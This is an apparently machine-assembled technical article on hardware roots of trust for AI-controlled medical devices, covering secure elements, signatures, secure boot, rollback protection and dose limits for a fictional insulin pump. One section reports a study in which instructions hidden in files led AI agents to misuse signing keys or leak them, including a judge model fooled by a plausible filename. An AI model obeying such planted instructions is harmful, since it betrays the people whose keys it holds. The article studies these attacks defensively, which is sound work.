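# Hardware root of trust for AI-controlled medical devices: secure elements, tamper response, remote attestation and FIPS 140-3

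## What does a hardware root of trust protect in an AI-controlled medical device?

A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of an electronic device that holds the device's keys and makes the first check on everything else that runs on it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *Hardware root of trust* as an "inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware" (built-in software) that maintains the integrity of information. Phones and payment cards have depended on such parts for years, and medical device makers can use the same kinds of chip.

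A hardware root of trust matters more in a device that sets its own treatment. An insulin pump that chooses its own doses acts hundreds of times a day, and nobody checks most of those doses beforehand. The patient depends on the dosing program, the limits on it, and the pump's ability to distinguish genuine instructions from forged ones. The root of trust directly protects only the keys and the first code to run, and it protects the rest through a series of checks that starts with them.

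### Why software cannot check itself

If a pump's software includes a routine that inspects the rest of the software and stops the pump when anything has changed, an attacker who can change the software can also change the routine so that it always reports success. A second routine that inspects the first has the same weakness. The chain of checks has to end at something that nothing else checks, and NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines a root of trust as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian information security glossary, adds that people must trust this part because they cannot detect its misbehaviour.

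A hardware root of trust must still be taken on faith, but it is easier to defend than one in software. The manufacturer puts the first instructions in memory that later software cannot rewrite, and the keys where the main processor cannot read them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives the usual reasons: malware cannot tamper with functions in hardware, and a smaller root leaves fewer components to take on faith. Each stage of start-up then checks the next before handing over to it, up to the operating system and beyond, in what engineers call a chain of trust.

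The chain establishes which software is running, but not whether that software is any good. ETSI notes that running a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the main processor that hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system, does not fix the program's flaws. In the same report, ETSI warns that if the hardware is compromised, the integrity checks are compromised too.

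### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, commonly 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Changing one number in a dosing model therefore changes its hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so if an attacker replaces both the file and the stored hash, the two will still match.

A message authentication code (MAC) solves that problem with a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one sent. Because both hold the key, either could forge the other's messages, so a MAC is a poor choice for anything a manufacturer sends to a million pumps under one key.

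A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The signer keeps the private key and can share the public key with everyone else, who can use it to check signatures but not make them. Reading the manufacturer's public key from a pump therefore doesn't help an attacker forge a signature, but the pump must still prevent anyone from replacing that key. According to ETSI, the standard way to protect data integrity is to hash the data and then sign the hash.

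A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named party, such as the pump with a given serial number. A nonce is a number used only once. A hospital's server sends a new random nonce with each query, and the pump includes it in the signed reply, so a recording of an earlier reply fails the check.

### What "AI-controlled" covers today

A hardware root of trust in an AI-controlled medical device mostly protects conventional control algorithms, whose rules engineers wrote down. Automated insulin delivery systems, for example, combine a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that commonly adjusts the dose every five minutes. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia et al., 2026) sorts the algorithms of the commercial systems into three classes, none of which requires a model trained on data. Omnipod 5, Control-IQ,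 CamAPS FX and DBLG1 use model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the dose that keeps the forecast closest to the target. MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the dose from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. MD-Logic uses fuzzy logic, which encodes clinicians' rules of thumb.

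Adaptive deep brain stimulation is simpler still, and works more like a thermostat than a neural network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's version for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the implant measures brain signals between 8 and 30 Hz near the electrode and adjusts stimulation in one of two modes. One mode raises stimulation when the signal is above a threshold and lowers it when the signal is below. The other uses two thresholds and holds stimulation steady when the signal is between them.

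Of the authorised devices, the iLet insulin system is the closest to a learning controller. The user describes a meal only as small, medium or large, and the software itself determines and commands the background, correction and meal doses. FDA says the algorithm "learns over time" to respond to the user's needs. That description establishes only that the algorithm adapts to its user, not that it runs a neural network trained on many patients' data.

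Neural networks have controlled insulin dosing in trials. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a pilot crossover study in which a neural-network controller kept patients in the target glucose range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established model predictive control algorithm. Glucose was too low 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the established algorithm. The network needed one-sixth of the computation, which is useful in a device with a small battery. The review calls for longer trials, and for evidence on safety and on unannounced meals and exercise, before anyone relies on such controllers.

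A reader can't tell from the label "AI" which kind of algorithm a device contains. One review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Wearable Sensing Technologies*, calls insulin pumps AI-driven but lists fuzzy logic, MPC and PID as their foundation. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices Here To Stay?*, an article by the law firm Baker Sterchi Cowden & Rice, quotes a definition broad enough to include MPC: any machine-based system that makes predictions or decisions toward objectives set by people. FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't settle the question either. According to its introduction, the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and the list is not comprehensive. MedTech Dive (2026) found that most of the listed devices are for radiology rather than drug dosing.

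A root of trust protects a threshold rule and a neural network in much the same way. Both are files that a manufacturer can hash and sign, and both produce a number that another component turns into treatment. But while an engineer can read a threshold rule and work out what it will do for every input, nobody can do that with a large network, so the device has to rely more on limits outside the network.

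People are also becoming less involved in controlling these devices. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, covers the first human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, which followed 24 adults over three consecutive three-week phases. The results suggested that the system may hold its glucose targets even when users do not announce meals. Skipping announcements would save users a chore, but it would also remove an occasion when someone looks at the pump.

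### The example pump and its governance logic

The example pump is fictional. It has four parts that matter here:

- A main processor runs the controller, an AI model that reads the glucose sensor and proposes a dose every five minutes.
- A secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip, stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them.
- A motor controller, a small separate chip with no AI model on it, drives the motor that pushes the insulin. ("Controller" alone always means the dosing algorithm.)
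- Two limits apply to whatever the model proposes: 0.5 units per step, and 3 units in any hour.

The per-dose limit alone would allow twelve doses of 0.5 units an hour, or 6 units, but the hourly limit stops the pump at 3. Six maximum doses, at minutes 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, use up that allowance, and the pump can give nothing more until minute 60. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. All six doses would therefore be in the body before the first had peaked, and the pump cannot remove them. A pump stuck at its hourly limit would still deliver 72 units in a day. The limits give somebody time to notice a wrong dose, but they do not correct it.

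Governance logic, which is not a standard term, means the code and data that determine what the controller may do. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers the same material under several headings, including authorization, code integrity, logging and updates. A single name is useful because an attacker who can rewrite any of these parts may not need to alter the model.

| Part | In the example pump | Keys that protect it |
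|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | 0.5 units per step, 3 units in any hour | The manufacturer's signing key; the pump holds the public half |
| Approved model versions | The hash of every model that may run | The same signing key |
| Update rules | Who may issue software, and a ban on going back to old versions | A separate update key; the pump holds the public half |
| Override rights | Who may pause automation, give a manual dose or change a setting | Keys and certificates for the patient's phone and the clinician's programmer |
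| Logging | Each proposed dose, delivered dose and changed setting | A device key, different in every pump, that authenticates each entry |

The manufacturer's private keys stay on its premises, so the pump's secure element cannot protect them. The secure element has to keep the device key secret, and the pump has to keep the public keys from being replaced. If the model adapted to its user, as the iLet's algorithm does, the manufacturer could not sign the adapted values in advance because they change from day to day. The pump would have to authenticate them with its own device key.

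Real devices have all of this under other names. In Medtronic's stimulator, the clinician sets upper and lower current limits for each patient, between 0 and 25.5 milliamps. A false value for either limit would change the treatment even if the algorithm were intact. Patients can pause the adaptive mode, and the implant then returns to a fixed level set by the clinician. According to the FDA, Medtronic had also shipped the adaptive feature, switched off, in stimulators that surgeons had already implanted. Launching it required no physical change, only permission for the dormant firmware to run, which is a clear example of governance logic.

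The iLet insulin pump shows two more pieces. One is a predetermined change control plan, which sets out which later changes the maker may introduce without a new submission. FDA (2026) cleared a version of the pump with this plan on 30 April 2026. The other is a time limit on running without the glucose sensor. The iLet has no manual mode. If it loses its sensor, it can run on finger-prick readings for 72 hours, then stops delivering insulin until the sensor is back, according to a comparison by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026). Choosing that limit is hard because a pump that stops can also hurt its user.

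### Who might interfere, and with what access

A remote attacker can reach the pump through its radio link, the patient's phone or the manufacturer's update server, without touching the pump. For this reason, FDA counts connected networks and servers as part of the medical device system. In Omnipod 5, the dosing algorithm runs inside the pump, but a phone or handheld unit can start and stop automation, give doses and change settings, according to T1D Exchange (2023), a US diabetes organisation. An attacker who controls such a phone can do all of this without breaking any cryptography. A single flaw can also expose every pump of that model to remote attack.

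Anyone who has the device, such as a thief, a researcher or a buyer of second-hand pumps, can open the case, read the memory chips and connect to test ports. With better equipment, they can measure the chip's power use to learn a key (a side-channel attack) or disturb its voltage so that it skips a check (fault injection). ETSI cautions that the effort may be prohibitive and that defenders should quantify it. If each pump has its own key, extracting that key exposes one patient rather than everyone who uses the product line.

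Service technicians and suppliers are hard to defend against because they have legitimate access. A technician has repair tools and valid credentials. A supplier handles the chips before the pump is built and may load the keys that everything later relies on, so a root of trust offers little protection against the people who make it. Chip production also involves many outside firms, and ETSI describes how an untrusted design tool or factory could insert a hidden malicious circuit.

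A patient may also want to modify the pump. This person has unlimited time with the device, knows every passcode and usually wants better treatment. Such patients are not a fringe case. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, counts six approved systems in clinical use, several unapproved do-it-yourself ones, and one approved system that grew out of the do-it-yourself project Loop. A secure element cannot distinguish this patient from a thief. The specification body GlobalPlatform (2026) requires every root of trust to have a single identifiable owner, and to be either unchangeable or changeable only under that owner's control. In a medical device, that owner will normally be the manufacturer, regardless of who paid for the pump. Whether the manufacturer should have this control is a dispute about rights and liability that better chips will not resolve.

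The last entry on the list need not involve an attacker. The controller may be wrong because its training data were poor, the sensor has drifted, or someone has fed it false readings. It already has all the access it needs, since the manufacturer signed it and its job is to propose doses. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, notes that engineers traditionally separate safety, which deals with random faults, from security, which deals with deliberate attack. It argues that in such systems the two kinds of failure often have similar consequences, and it calls for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands whatever the cause. That seems right for the example pump, because an extra half unit has the same effect on the body whether a software bug or an attacker caused it.

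### Four aims that people confuse

Vendors and standards describe all sorts of protection as "secure", and four different aims tend to get lost in the word.

A secure element's basic function is to keep keys secret by preventing anyone from copying them out of the chip. This does not prevent misuse of a key while it is inside the chip. Malicious software on the main processor may still send the secure element data to sign and receive a valid signature.

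Secure boot allows only approved code to load by having each stage of start-up check the signature of the next. This stops an unapproved model from running, but it does not protect against defects in an approved model or attacks that exploit approved software after start-up.

Enforcing limits means that the motor delivers no more than 0.5 units of insulin per step and 3 units per hour, whatever the main processor requests. This requires a check between the model and the motor, on hardware that the main processor cannot override.

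In remote attestation, the pump proves its state by sending signed evidence of what it is running to a remote party, which evaluates that evidence. This informs people but does not itself stop the pump, which can accurately report that it is running the wrong software and continue dosing.

GlobalPlatform lists nine security services that a root of trust may offer: authentication, confidentiality, identification, integrity, measurement, authorization, reporting, update and verification. Confidentiality keeps keys secret. Integrity, verification and update help ensure that the device runs approved code, and measurement, reporting and identification support attestation. Authorization comes closest to limiting the dose, but it only controls who may give an order and does not check whether the amount of insulin is too high. The device maker therefore has to build the dose limit separately, even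 if the chip offers all nine services.

If a sensor drifts, it might report a glucose level of 250 mg/dL when the patient's is actually 90. This can happen in the example pump even when every key is secret, the software is exactly what the manufacturer approved, and the hospital's server has just received truthful evidence of both. The model, working as designed, then proposes 0.5 units of insulin at every step, and only the pump's limits stop it, after 25 minutes and 3 units. Many adults would feel unwell and need some sugar. For a small child, 3 units could be dangerous, so someone with clinical knowledge has to choose the limit before any chip can protect it.

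## How does a secure element use a key without revealing it?

The example pump's main processor never receives the device key that authenticates the pump's log. To get a signature, it sends a hash to the secure element, which signs it and returns the result.

### Why the signature does not give the key away

Secure elements for small devices commonly sign with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The private key is a secret number d, usually 256 bits long. The public key is a point on a curve, Q = d × G, where G is a fixed, public point. Computing Q from d takes less than a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute d from Q on an ordinary computer.

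To sign a message whose hash is z, the chip draws a new random number k and computes the point k × G. The horizontal coordinate of that point gives a number r. The chip then computes

s = (z + r × d) / k (modulo n)

where n is a fixed number that belongs to the curve, and "modulo n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n, as hours wrap around at 12. The signature is the pair (r, s). An eavesdropper may know z, r and s, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k.

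So k has to stay secret too. Anyone who learns it can solve for the key: d = (s × k − z) / r. Using the same k twice also exposes the key, because both signatures then have the same r. Subtracting one equation from the other gives k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and d follows. A secure element therefore has its own random number generator, which draws on physical noise in the chip.

### Inside the chip

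A secure element is a small computer. *Blockchain and Secure Element, a Hybrid Approach for Secure Energy Smart Meter* gives a typical area of 25 square millimetres, with less than 1 MB of read-only memory and less than 15 KB of working memory. One processor interprets commands and another does the cryptographic arithmetic. Protected storage is also small, up to 100 KB in the SE05x family, according to a guide for medical device makers from the Dutch chipmaker NXP (2024). A dosing model with a million parameters, at one byte each, would need ten times that, so the pump has to store the model elsewhere. The secure element can hold the model's hash.

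The protected memory also contains a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down, even if someone cuts the power. The pump can use it to number its log entries.

The other parts protect against an attacker with laboratory equipment. A chip's power use depends slightly on the bits it is handling. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the power use over many operations, guesses a few bits of the key at a time, and keeps the guess that best predicts the recordings. *Enabling Secure Data Exchange through the IOTA Tangle for IoT Constrained Devices* lists this attack as a threat to secure elements, along with opening the package to reach the silicon. A common defence, masking, splits each secret value into random pieces and processes them separately, so that the power use at any one moment reveals little about the true value.

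A chip can guard against fault injection by doing a calculation twice and releasing the result only if both answers agree. Most secure elements also monitor their voltage and temperature and have an active shield over the circuit, according to *Performance Analysis of Secure Elements for IoT* (2021), a comparison of five chips by researchers from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and NatWest. These measures make an attack slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

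### The life of a key

Generating a private key inside the chip is safest because no copy exists anywhere else. Two of the five chips in the comparison, Infineon's OPTIGA Trust X and the first version of its Trust M, do not accept private keys from outside. Alternatively, the chip vendor can load keys in its own factory. NXP's *SE052 Configuration Details* (2024) explains that, with the SE052F, the device maker can read out the public keys or identity numbers during production and register them with its servers. The maker then doesn't have to run a key-loading facility, but it does have to trust the vendor's.

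Someone outside the chip can't see where a key came from, so the chip has to supply evidence. NXP's *SE050E* (2022), the user guidelines for a related chip, describes how that chip returns the public key with the chip's serial number, a fresh random value and a counter reading, all signed with an attestation key that NXP loaded. The chip also records whether each key was generated internally, loaded from outside or supplied by NXP.

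A secure element also limits how each key can be used. Whoever creates a key on the SE050E attaches a policy that lists which users may do what with it, and nobody can change that policy later. The example pump's device key needs permission to sign and little else. Maxim's MAXQ1061 ties the rules to the chip's life-cycle stage, so a factory can have rights that end once the pump ships. Microchip's ATECC608B does not produce random numbers until the maker has configured and locked it. Developers find this a nuisance, but it makes it hard to ship an unlocked pump by mistake.

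To replace a key, the maker creates a new one, certifies it, and has the server accept both keys for a while before dropping the old one. NXP sells a cloud service that does this remotely for devices already in use.

A factory reset on the SE050E deletes the keys the device maker added but not the ones NXP loaded. A discarded pump that uses an NXP key as its identity can therefore still produce valid signatures after a reset, so the manufacturer has to revoke the pump's certificate. NXP also tells device makers to set the credential that controls the reset, because otherwise an attacker could remove a pump's identity without knowing any secret.

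### One signing request, step by step

Suppose the example pump delivers 0.4 units at 14:35 and has to sign log entry 10,482.

1. The main processor writes the record and computes its hash. In the five-chip comparison, hashing 32 bytes took 0.08 milliseconds on the main processor and 20.5 on NXP's SE050. Hashing involves no secret, so there is no reason to move it.
2. The processor puts the hash in a command that identifies the key by number, encrypts the command, and adds a MAC.
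3. The secure element checks the MAC and then the key's policy. If either check fails, it rejects the command.
4. It draws k, computes r and s, and returns them in 64 bytes with another MAC.
5. The processor checks the reply and stores the signature next to the record.

The encryption protects traffic on the circuit board's wires. Without it, anyone who opened the case could attach a probe to the wires and read or alter the traffic. *Performance Analysis of Secure Elements for IoT* identifies tampering with random numbers as a particular danger, because the main processor may use the secure element's random numbers for its own cryptography.

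NXP's secure elements use a GlobalPlatform protocol called SCP03 to set up a secure channel with the main processor. According to NXP, both chips hold the same three 128-bit keys, and each proves to the other that it has them. The channel is optional, and its default keys are the same for every chip of a given type. NXP lists these keys in its documentation, so a maker who never replaces them gets very little protection. Even if the maker does replace them, the main processor keeps its copies in its own memory, where an attacker has a better chance of extracting them than from the secure element.

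### What a signature costs the battery

The five-chip comparison measured the time and energy for one ECDSA signature, counting both the secure element and the main processor that waits for it.

| Where the signing happens | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the main processor | 185 ms | 5.20 mJ |
| NXP SE050 | 49 ms | 2.65 mJ |
| Infineon OPTIGA Trust M | 77 ms | 4.37 mJ |
| Infineon OPTIGA Trust X | 77 ms | 4.50 mJ |
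| Microchip ATECC608B | 93 ms | 3.08 mJ |
| Maxim MAXQ1061 | 305 ms | 25.5 mJ |

Four of the five chips used less time and energy than software, while the MAXQ1061 used almost five times as much energy. None of the delays matters to a pump that doses every five minutes. Opening a secure session with a server uses more energy than signing. It takes 98.5 millijoules in software and 36.2 with the Trust M, so a device on a small battery should open few sessions.

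Implants have the least energy to spare. *FPGA-Enabled, Smart Implants* (Strydis, Veselka and colleagues, 2026) assumes a pacemaker that uses 20 microjoules per pacing pulse and delivers 10,000 pulses a day. One SE050 signature uses as much energy as about 130 of these pulses. An implant that signed a record every five minutes would use 0.76 joules a day on signatures, nearly four times what it uses on pacing.

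A year of such signing would use only 0.7% of the battery that Strydis and colleagues assume, which stores 6.3 amp-hours, or about 41,000 joules at 1.8 volts. A secure element that drew 5 microamps in standby would use about as much energy in a year without signing anything. For an implant, standby current deserves at least as much attention as the energy per signature.

These figures do not apply to other processors. *Energy-Aware Digital Signatures for Embedded Medical Devices* (2019) reports that a 2,200 mAh battery lasts for only 6,173 ECDSA signatures in software. A pump that signed every dose record would drain the battery in three weeks. At 3.3 volts, each signature uses about 4 joules, some 800 times the software figure in the table. Most of the difference presumably comes from the processor and the code, so a designer has to measure energy use on the actual hardware.

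### Other places to keep a key

| Option | What it stores | What it resists | Power and delay | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | Keys, certificates and counters, in tens of kilobytes | Malware that tries to read keys; probing, side channels and faults | 49 to 305 ms per ECDSA signature | An extra chip, plus key loading |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Keys, and hashes of the software that started | Much the same, if it is a separate chip | 341 ms per RSA signature on one Infineon chip | An extra chip, plus its supporting software |
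| TEE | Keys and whole programs | Malware in the ordinary operating system; much less against physical attack | No second chip to wait for | No extra chip, but more engineering |
| On-chip security block | Encrypted keys in ordinary flash memory | Malware that tries to read keys; little tamper detection | Usually faster and more frugal than a secure element | Comes with the processor |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | No stored key; the chip rebuilds it when needed | Cloning, and reading the memory of a switched-off device | Error correction at each rebuild | Little extra circuitry, plus enrolment |

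A TPM is a security chip with a standard set of commands, commonly found in personal computers. The distinction between a TPM and a secure element is partly convention, since the SE050E can also keep hashes of the software that started, like a TPM. NXP, which sells secure elements, argues that they allow more flexible usage rules than a TPM and can be bound to one processor. The TPM figure in the table is for RSA, an older signature method, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECDSA times.

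A TEE has far more memory than a secure element because it uses the main processor's, and it can run a complete program as well as hold a key. But it shares a chip with the software it is meant to guard against, and most main processors lack a secure element's shields and sensors. Designers can also combine a TEE with a secure element. Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.0* (2021) treats secure elements and TPMs as "trusted subsystems" that the isolated part of the processor can call on.

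An on-chip security block is cryptographic hardware built into the main processor. According to *Crypto Acceleration for IoT* (Noseda and Ruest, 2021), processors with such a block usually have no tamper-resistant memory. They encrypt the keys and store them in standard flash, which holds several times as much as a secure element and wears out more slowly.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small manufacturing differences in a chip. In the most common kind, the transistors in each memory cell differ slightly, so most cells settle on the same value every time the power comes on. The chip reads many cells, corrects the few that have flipped, and turns the pattern into a key. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists temperature, voltage and ageing as causes of flipped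 bits. It also cites work that found electromagnetic leakage in another kind of PUF, so having no stored key doesn't rule out side-channel attacks. An implant stays near body temperature, which helps keep the bits stable, but it has to work for years, so ageing is still a concern. If too many bits flip, the chip can't recover the key, and a surgeon may have to replace the implant.

A secure element looks like the right choice for the example pump, because a thief or a curious owner can examine the pump for months. An on-chip block is easier to justify in an implant, which has little room and which nobody can reach without surgery. That argument fails if implants share keys, since an attacker could buy a new implant or obtain one that a surgeon has removed.

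### A secret key can still be misused

Malicious software on the pump's main processor can get valid signatures without reading the device key, because it has the channel keys and can send the signing commands. The secure element receives a 32-byte hash, which doesn't show whether the dose record is true or false. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component that uses its real authority on someone else's behalf without detecting it.

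Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured the problem in AI agents, language models that carry out office tasks such as signing documents. ("Hardware keystore" covers secure elements, TPMs and similar devices.) They hid instructions in the files that three models read, for example to sign a different contract. With a keystore and no other checks, the attacker got the signature in 18 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the hidden instructions were to reveal the key itself. The models revealed it 8 times when it was in an ordinary file, and never when it was in the keystore. Across all 144 runs, the attacker succeeded 18.1% of the time, which is the paper's headline figure.

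Sambrook and Sovio then put several checks between the agent and the keystore. Each session allowed at most 15 signatures and lasted five minutes. Before the agent read anything, the person in charge registered the hash of the document to be signed, and the system rejected every other hash. With all the checks on, the attacker failed in all 144 runs.

When nobody could identify the document in advance, a human had to approve the request. But in the attack trials, unanswered requests timed out and counted as blocked, so the experiment didn't test what a tired person would approve. A second language model also judged whether each request matched the original instruction. It blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file named "appendix_b.txt", but none of the 60 attempts with a file named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt".

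The results don't transfer directly to a medical device. Sambrook and Sovio ran their checks in software on the host computer and assumed its operating system kernel was sound. A pump designer has to plan for a kernel that isn't, so the checks need to move into the secure element or another chip that the main processor can't rewrite. Registering a hash in advance would work for a software update or a new setting, but not for a dose that depends on the next glucose reading.

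### Defences for the example pump

The pump's designer can start by replacing "sign this hash" with a narrower command. Many secure elements can run small added programs, and such a program could provide a command that accepts only a dose and a time. The chip would build the record itself in a fixed format, add a counter value, and sign the result. A compromised processor could still submit a false dose, but it couldn't use the log key to sign a change of settings. The SE050E can go further for some data by reading a sensor over its own wires and signing the reading without the main processor's help, although it would also sign wrong readings from a sensor that has drifted.

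If the secure element itself increments the counter for every signature, the server can use the counter to detect extra requests after the fact, but not to prevent them. The example pump signs 288 dose records a day, so an overnight jump of 5,000 means that something has been collecting extra signatures.

A rate limit does prevent some misuse of the key. The pump normally signs 12 records an hour, so a limit of 20 would leave room for a few unusual events. To enforce the limit, the secure element needs a clock that the main processor can't change. Without one, the secure element could use a fixed allowance of signatures that the manufacturer's server renews. In either case, an attacker could deliberately use up the available signatures and leave the pump unable to sign genuine records. The pump should keep delivering insulin when that happens, because interrupting treatment is much more dangerous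 than leaving a gap in the log.

Physical confirmation requires a person to press a button before the chip will use the key. Doing that 288 times a day is impractical, so it suits rare actions, such as pairing a new clinician's programmer. The button has to connect directly to the secure element, since otherwise malware on the main processor could fake a press. If the main processor controls the screen, the patient may read one request and approve another. Some versions of NXP's chips have their own contactless interface, which could carry a confirmation from the clinician's programmer without passing through the main processor.

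### Why every pump needs its own keys

Suppose that extracting a key from one pump costs an attacker $100,000 in equipment and labour, and that the manufacturer has sold a million pumps (both numbers are invented). If all the pumps share one master key, the attacker can then impersonate any of them, for ten cents per pump. If each pump has its own key, the attacker can impersonate only the pump whose key was extracted.

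A leak is also easier to clean up when each pump has its own key, because the manufacturer only has to revoke one certificate and replace one pump. If a million pumps share a key, the manufacturer has to replace it in all of them, and it can't safely use the old key to deliver the new one because the attacker can forge those messages too. NXP's *EdgeLock SE05x for device-to-device authentication* (2022) warns that leaking any private key compromises the whole system's security. That is true of a shared key, but with separate keys and a server that checks for revoked certificates, the damage should stop at one device.

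Some manufacturers derive each device's key from a master key and the device's serial number, so they don't have to store every key. An attacker who extracts one device's key learns nothing about the others, but the master key must never be inside a pump, and anyone who steals it from the factory can compute every device's key. If each pump generates its own key pair, there is no master key, and the manufacturer only has to keep a list of public keys. If someone stole the key that signs the pumps' certificates and certified a fake pump, a server that checks the list would reject it because its public key isn't there.

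## How does the device ensure that only approved software, models and limits load?

To check software, the example pump needs the manufacturer's public key, stored where nobody can replace it, and code that always runs first and uses that key. Neither has to be secret. Secure boot, the chain of signature checks at start-up, builds on these two parts.

### From reset to the first dose

After a reset, the pump's main processor starts running code at a fixed address in read-only memory, the boot ROM. Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.1* (2023), a set of design rules for connected devices, recommends keeping this code small and simple because mistakes in it can't be corrected after the chip is made. The boot ROM therefore checks only the bootloader, a larger program that the manufacturer can update, and the bootloader does the remaining checks.

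| Code that is running | What it checks | Public key it uses | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Bootloader | Boot key, fixed in the chip | Tries the spare copy; if that fails too, the main processor stays off and the motor controller sounds an alarm |
| Bootloader | Operating system | Software key, inside the bootloader | Starts the previous version, if the pump still allows it |
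| Operating system | Dosing application | The same software key | Starts the previous version, if the pump still allows it |
| Dosing application | Model, limits, and the manifest that links them | A separate key for each | Loads the previous approved set, or leaves automation off |

The signature has to cover more than the code. Arm's list of what to sign includes the version number and the entry point, which is the address where the program starts. If an attacker could change the entry point, the pump might start a genuine program partway through and skip a safety check.

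If an insulin pump stays off after failing a software check, its user goes without insulin. Arm recommends storing at least two copies of the software where memory permits, so that one can always start. In *Hardening IoMT Medical Devices*, Gogulamudi, an engineering manager at GE HealthCare, describes an update routine that uses two slots. The device installs the new version in the inactive slot, then switches to starting from that slot. If the battery dies during installation, the device still has the old version.

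Secure boot checks software only at start-up, and a pump that sleeps between doses may go months without a restart. When a device wakes from a low-power mode, Arm requires it to check that nobody has altered its saved state or replaced it with an older version, and to restart fully if somebody has.

### Measured boot and sealing

Measured boot records what loads and blocks nothing. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), in *ASSURED*, a design for updating small connected devices, call it authenticated boot. Each stage hashes the next one, adds the hash to a protected register, and runs the next stage whatever the hash was. The register has a fixed size, so the device mixes each new hash into the old contents:

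R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the next stage, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register R but cannot set it to a chosen value. If someone replaces the operating system, the final value of R changes, and no later program can hide the change.

The pump can send R to a hospital's server as part of remote attestation, or it can use R itself, for sealing. Sealing releases a secret only when the measurements match. One method derives an encryption key from R and a secret that never leaves the chip:

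K = KDF(device secret, R)

where KDF, a key derivation function, is a one-way calculation. When the approved software has started, K is the same as last time and decrypts the stored secret. After any other start-up, K is a different number and the decryption fails. This method has no yes-or-no check that an attacker could skip by fault injection.

The example pump can use sealing to protect the channel keys its main processor uses to command the secure element. A modified operating system then can't read the keys, but an attacker who takes over the approved software after start-up can, because the pump has already unsealed them.

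Arm's rules include a coarser version of this. The chip cannot derive its normal storage keys in debug mode, the state in which a technician can inspect its memory, so opening the debug port doesn't give access to the stored data.

Updates make sealing risky. A new operating system changes R, so before restarting, the old software has to reseal every secret to the value of R that the new version will produce. If it gets that value wrong, the secure element won't release the secrets to the pump. The pump should therefore be able to deliver insulin without any sealed secret.

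### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 6 of the pump's software has a flaw in its radio code and version 7 fixes it. The manufacturer's signature on version 6 is still valid, so an attacker could reinstall that version and use the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version, c, in a monotonic counter, which nobody can lower. The pump runs version v only if v ≥ c, so version 6 no longer starts once c reaches 7.

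The harder decision is when to raise c. Arm describes two policies. In the first, the boot ROM raises the minimum as soon as a newer version passes its checks. This quickly prevents attackers from using the old flaw, but the pump can't return to the earlier version if version 7 starts normally and then doses badly. In the second, the pump waits for an authenticated message from the manufacturer that version 7 has no known faults. Attackers can still use the old flaw until the message arrives, and they can prolong that period by blocking the message.

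It makes sense for the example pump to keep separate counters for the minimum software version and the minimum model version. A published security flaw may attract attackers within days, so the pump can raise the software minimum as soon as it has the fix. A dosing fault may take weeks to show up, so the pump can wait to raise the model minimum until the manufacturer has seen some weeks of dosing data. If the new model turns out badly after the minimum has gone up, the manufacturer can sign the old weights again under a new number. For example, model 11 reissued as model 13 passes the check.

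The table of limits also needs its own counter, because an outdated table still has a valid signature. If the manufacturer has cut a limit from 5 units an hour to 3, a signature check alone would still accept the earlier table.

### Separate signatures for the model and its limits

Packing the software, the weights and the limits into one file and signing it once is the simplest way to extend secure boot to the model, but it lets anyone who can get a new model signed change the limits too. The parts also need different approvers. An engineer can confirm that a file is the right build, while a clinician has to judge whether a limit of 3 units an hour is safe for a particular group of patients.

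Separate keys let the manufacturer divide that authority. Asokan and colleagues describe an existing scheme, The Update Framework (TUF), in which an offline root key certifies the keys for other roles. Each role can approve only certain files, and the device can require several signatures before it accepts a file. In the example pump, someone who stole the model team's key could sign a bad model but could not raise the hourly limit.

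Separate signatures also let an attacker combine genuine files that nobody approved for use together. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a children's version of the pump, with limits of 0.1 units per step and 0.6 units an hour. If someone installs the adult table on a child's pump, its signature is still valid, but the hourly limit is five times too high.

A manifest prevents this. It is a short signed file that lists which parts belong together. The one for the children's pump might contain:

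- the pump version it applies to (children's)
- dosing application 7 and its hash
- model 12 and its hash
- limits table 5 and its hash
- its own number, 41, for rollback protection
- signatures from the engineering lead and the clinical safety lead

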